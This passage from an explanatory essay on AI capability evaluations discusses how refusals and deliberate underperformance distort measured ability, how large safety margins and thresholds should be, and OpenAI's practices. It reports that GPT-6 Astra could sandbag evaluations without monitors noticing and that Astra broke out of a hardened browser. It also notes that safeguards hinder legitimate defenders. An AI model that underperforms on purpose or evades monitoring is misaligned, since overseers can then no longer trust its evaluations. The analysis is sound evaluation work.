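The 29% is a sensible guess only if the agent refused and quit on tasks of average difficulty. If it tended to quit on the hardest ones, the true figure would be lower. If it refused the most explicitly dangerous requests, which need not be the hardest, the true figure could be higher or lower. The agent's ability therefore lies somewhere between 13% and 67%. That range is too wide to compare with a threshold, so the evaluator should fix the failures and run the 48 attempts again.

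OpenAI's framework requires something close to this. Its tests are supposed to use a version of the model with hardly any safety refusals, the highest settings and the best available scaffold. Whether a weakness can be fixed also depends on the user's access to the model. If OpenAI planned to publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, testers would also try training it further, because attackers could do so. Users of a closed model have fewer ways to fix a persistent weakness.

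Refusals can change quickly. When SecureBio tested an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra without the automatic filters, it rarely refused requests about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. Judging the model's underlying ability from either variant's refusals would have been misleading, so SecureBio also tested a variant with no biological safeguards.

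Deliberate underperformance is harder to correct. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, could underperform on evaluations without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI's tests also suggest that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions, so this isn't evidence that it held back on its own initiative. But the result means a transcript with no signs of underperformance is no longer good evidence that the model tried its best. OpenAI calls for testing methods that overcome this behaviour or, failing that, a conservative upper estimate of what the model could have done.

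### How large a safety margin?

Even a well-run test will miss some ability, so evaluators need to act before the measured result reaches the level that worries them. OpenAI sets some of its trigger levels in advance as "indicative thresholds", which are scores on automated tests that suggest a model may have reached a capability level. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, then weighs all the evidence and can ask for deeper tests. Setting the score in advance makes it harder to explain away an inconvenient result, although the committee could still do so.

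A sensible margin has to cover chance variation in scores, especially when a model has made only a few dozen attempts, and any gains that better prompting, tools or training might bring after the test. The size of those gains is mostly guesswork, but evaluators can estimate it by retesting an older model with new methods and measuring how much its score rises.

Progress between models calls for a different precaution. Developers need time to build safeguards before the next model arrives, which is why OpenAI began planning for High in cyber before any model had reached it. OpenAI's score on hacking challenges rose by 49 points in three months, more than any reasonable margin for GPT-5 would have covered. The margin didn't need to cover that rise, because OpenAI could test the new model separately.

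Evaluators could also define the margin by how much help the model needs to succeed. If the threshold concerns a model acting alone, they might require safeguards as soon as the model succeeds with a rough plan. Under that rule, o3 would have stayed below High on OpenAI's range. It would have crossed the threshold if they required safeguards once it succeeded with partial solver code. This kind of margin is easier to interpret than one in percentage points because it describes an attacker who can supply that help. It works only if the hints are realistic and the same for every model.

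OpenAI gave a practical example of a margin in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that, because of early results, the company could no longer rule out that Astra was Critical in cyber. OpenAI immediately tightened security and paused internal work that didn't meet the new requirements. Twenty-five days later, it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. If it had waited for that conclusion to act, work on the model would have continued under weaker controls for more than three weeks.

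Acting on "cannot rule out" means requiring evidence that a model isn't dangerous, whereas the usual approach requires evidence that it is. This is appropriate when a mistake could be catastrophic, but it has drawbacks. The safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, and OpenAI acknowledged that they could also hinder legitimate users. Some of those users are defenders trying to fix the flaws that an attacker would exploit. A very wide margin would also put almost every capable model above the threshold, so the threshold would no longer help anyone decide where to concentrate their efforts.

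### Should thresholds rest on outcomes alone?

A sceptic might say that this analysis has no place in a decision about danger, which should depend only on whether the attack works. Causes are hard to establish, the labels depend on the codebook, and a developer that wants to release a model has an incentive to choose the most reassuring explanation for the model's failures. On this view, evaluators should publish the success rate, compare it with a level fixed in advance, and leave the diagnosis to the engineers who improve the model.

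The sceptic is right that the cause doesn't matter when a model succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra broke out of a hardened browser, and its classification didn't depend on whether it did so through knowledge or persistence. No account of a model's weaknesses should lower a classification that a demonstrated ability supports. But even successes need some interpretation, as Zero Energy shows. According to Thesis9, a setup error there gave Astra a head start, and no security team was watching the network, so its twelve successes don't establish that it would succeed against a defended company.

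A failed test shows only that the model failed with the agent, budget and help the evaluator chose. To place a model below a danger threshold, the evaluator must predict that it would also fail with the help a real attacker could supply, and that prediction depends on why it failed the test. If o3 lacked only solver code, an attacker who could write that code might succeed, so o3's success rate of zero in the test would not predict the attacker's result.

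Much of the disagreement disappears if evaluators test the model alone, with a larger budget, with a novice and with an expert, and compare each result with the threshold for that case. Evaluators then don't have to agree on whether a failure was due to knowledge or planning. But expert trials are expensive, and in biology nobody is allowed to produce the outcome that matters. Where direct tests are impossible, evaluators still have to reason from causes, and they should say which explanation they rely on so that others can test it.
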